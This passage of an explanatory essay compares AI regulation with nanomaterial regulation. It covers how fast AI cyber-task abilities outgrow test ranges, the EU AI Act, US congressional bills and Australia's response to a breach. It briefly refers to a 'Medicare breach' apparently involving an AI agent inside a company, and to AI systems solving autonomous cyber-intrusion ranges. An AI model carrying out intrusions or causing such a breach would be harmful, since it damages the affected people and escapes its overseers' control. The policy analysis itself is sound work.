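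The greater difficulty is that AI tests can become too easy almost at once, because models improve while testers build a range. AISI had estimated that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen below five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. If the doubling time is *D* months and a test takes *T* months to prepare, the tasks models can complete grow in the meantime by a factor of

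2^(*T*/*D*)

If the length of the tasks that models can complete doubles every five months, it will double in the time it takes to build a range that needs five months of work. Over 18 months, it will grow about 12-fold. These figures are rough and the trend may change, but AISI has warned that models may overtake new ranges before it finishes them.

The OECD took 11 years to publish its first test guideline for nanomaterials. Only about eight months passed between the first success on The Last Ones and the announcement that two models had solved Zero Energy. AI testers cannot wait for a similar international agreement before they start, but they can compare results as they go. They also need to start on the next range before models solve the current one. The NCSC has already told organisations to treat cyber risk assessments from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date.

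### How the law divides the work

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for models and for uses. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft, and test it, including by simulating attacks and misuse.

As adopted in 2024, the act presumes such a risk if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Like the 100-nanometre limit, this figure is easy to state but only loosely related to danger. For example, Moonshot's filtering changed what the model could do but would hardly change the amount of computation.

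The rules for high-risk systems cover listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in products such as medical devices. Developers must manage the risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and show before sale that the system meets the requirements. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had moved the start of these duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. The duties were delayed partly because the technical standards were not ready. EU chemicals law had the same problem when it required data on nanoforms two years before the OECD published guidelines for measuring them.

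The delay makes little difference for network intrusion. An ordinary customer-service agent or a tool used only for cybersecurity would not usually count as high-risk, so the EU relies mainly on its rules for models. The delay matters more for someone whose job application goes through an automated hiring tool.

The United States had no equivalent federal law in early December 2026. OpenAI works with CAISI under a voluntary agreement, so the government depends on the company's willingness to take part, as with the early nanomaterial schemes. In *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), the news site Transformer described three main proposals in Congress, all of which would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

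They differ in how much they would require:

- **The FRONTIER Act** sets no binding federal safety standards.
- **The MONITOR Act** would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, much as medicines law does for a new drug.
- **The SAFE AI Act**, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable to third parties for their models' unintended actions. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

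Nanotechnology regulators had their best chance of getting data when they could refuse a sale, which is a good argument for requiring approval before an AI model is released. But that requirement would not have prevented the Medicare breach, because the agent was internal to the company. Evaluators inside the company would have had a better chance of noticing the problem, if they had access to its internal tests.

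Australia's government responded to the breach on 10 November by accepting all 18 recommendations of a review. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reported plans for a regulator that could evaluate models independently and penalise companies. The review asked the government only to "consider" compulsory reporting of incidents within a time limit, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

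A British bill would require essential services, such as hospitals and power companies, to report a serious cyberattack within 24 hours. That kind of duty falls on the victim, and in the Medicare case the victim did not know about the attack until OpenAI's email arrived.
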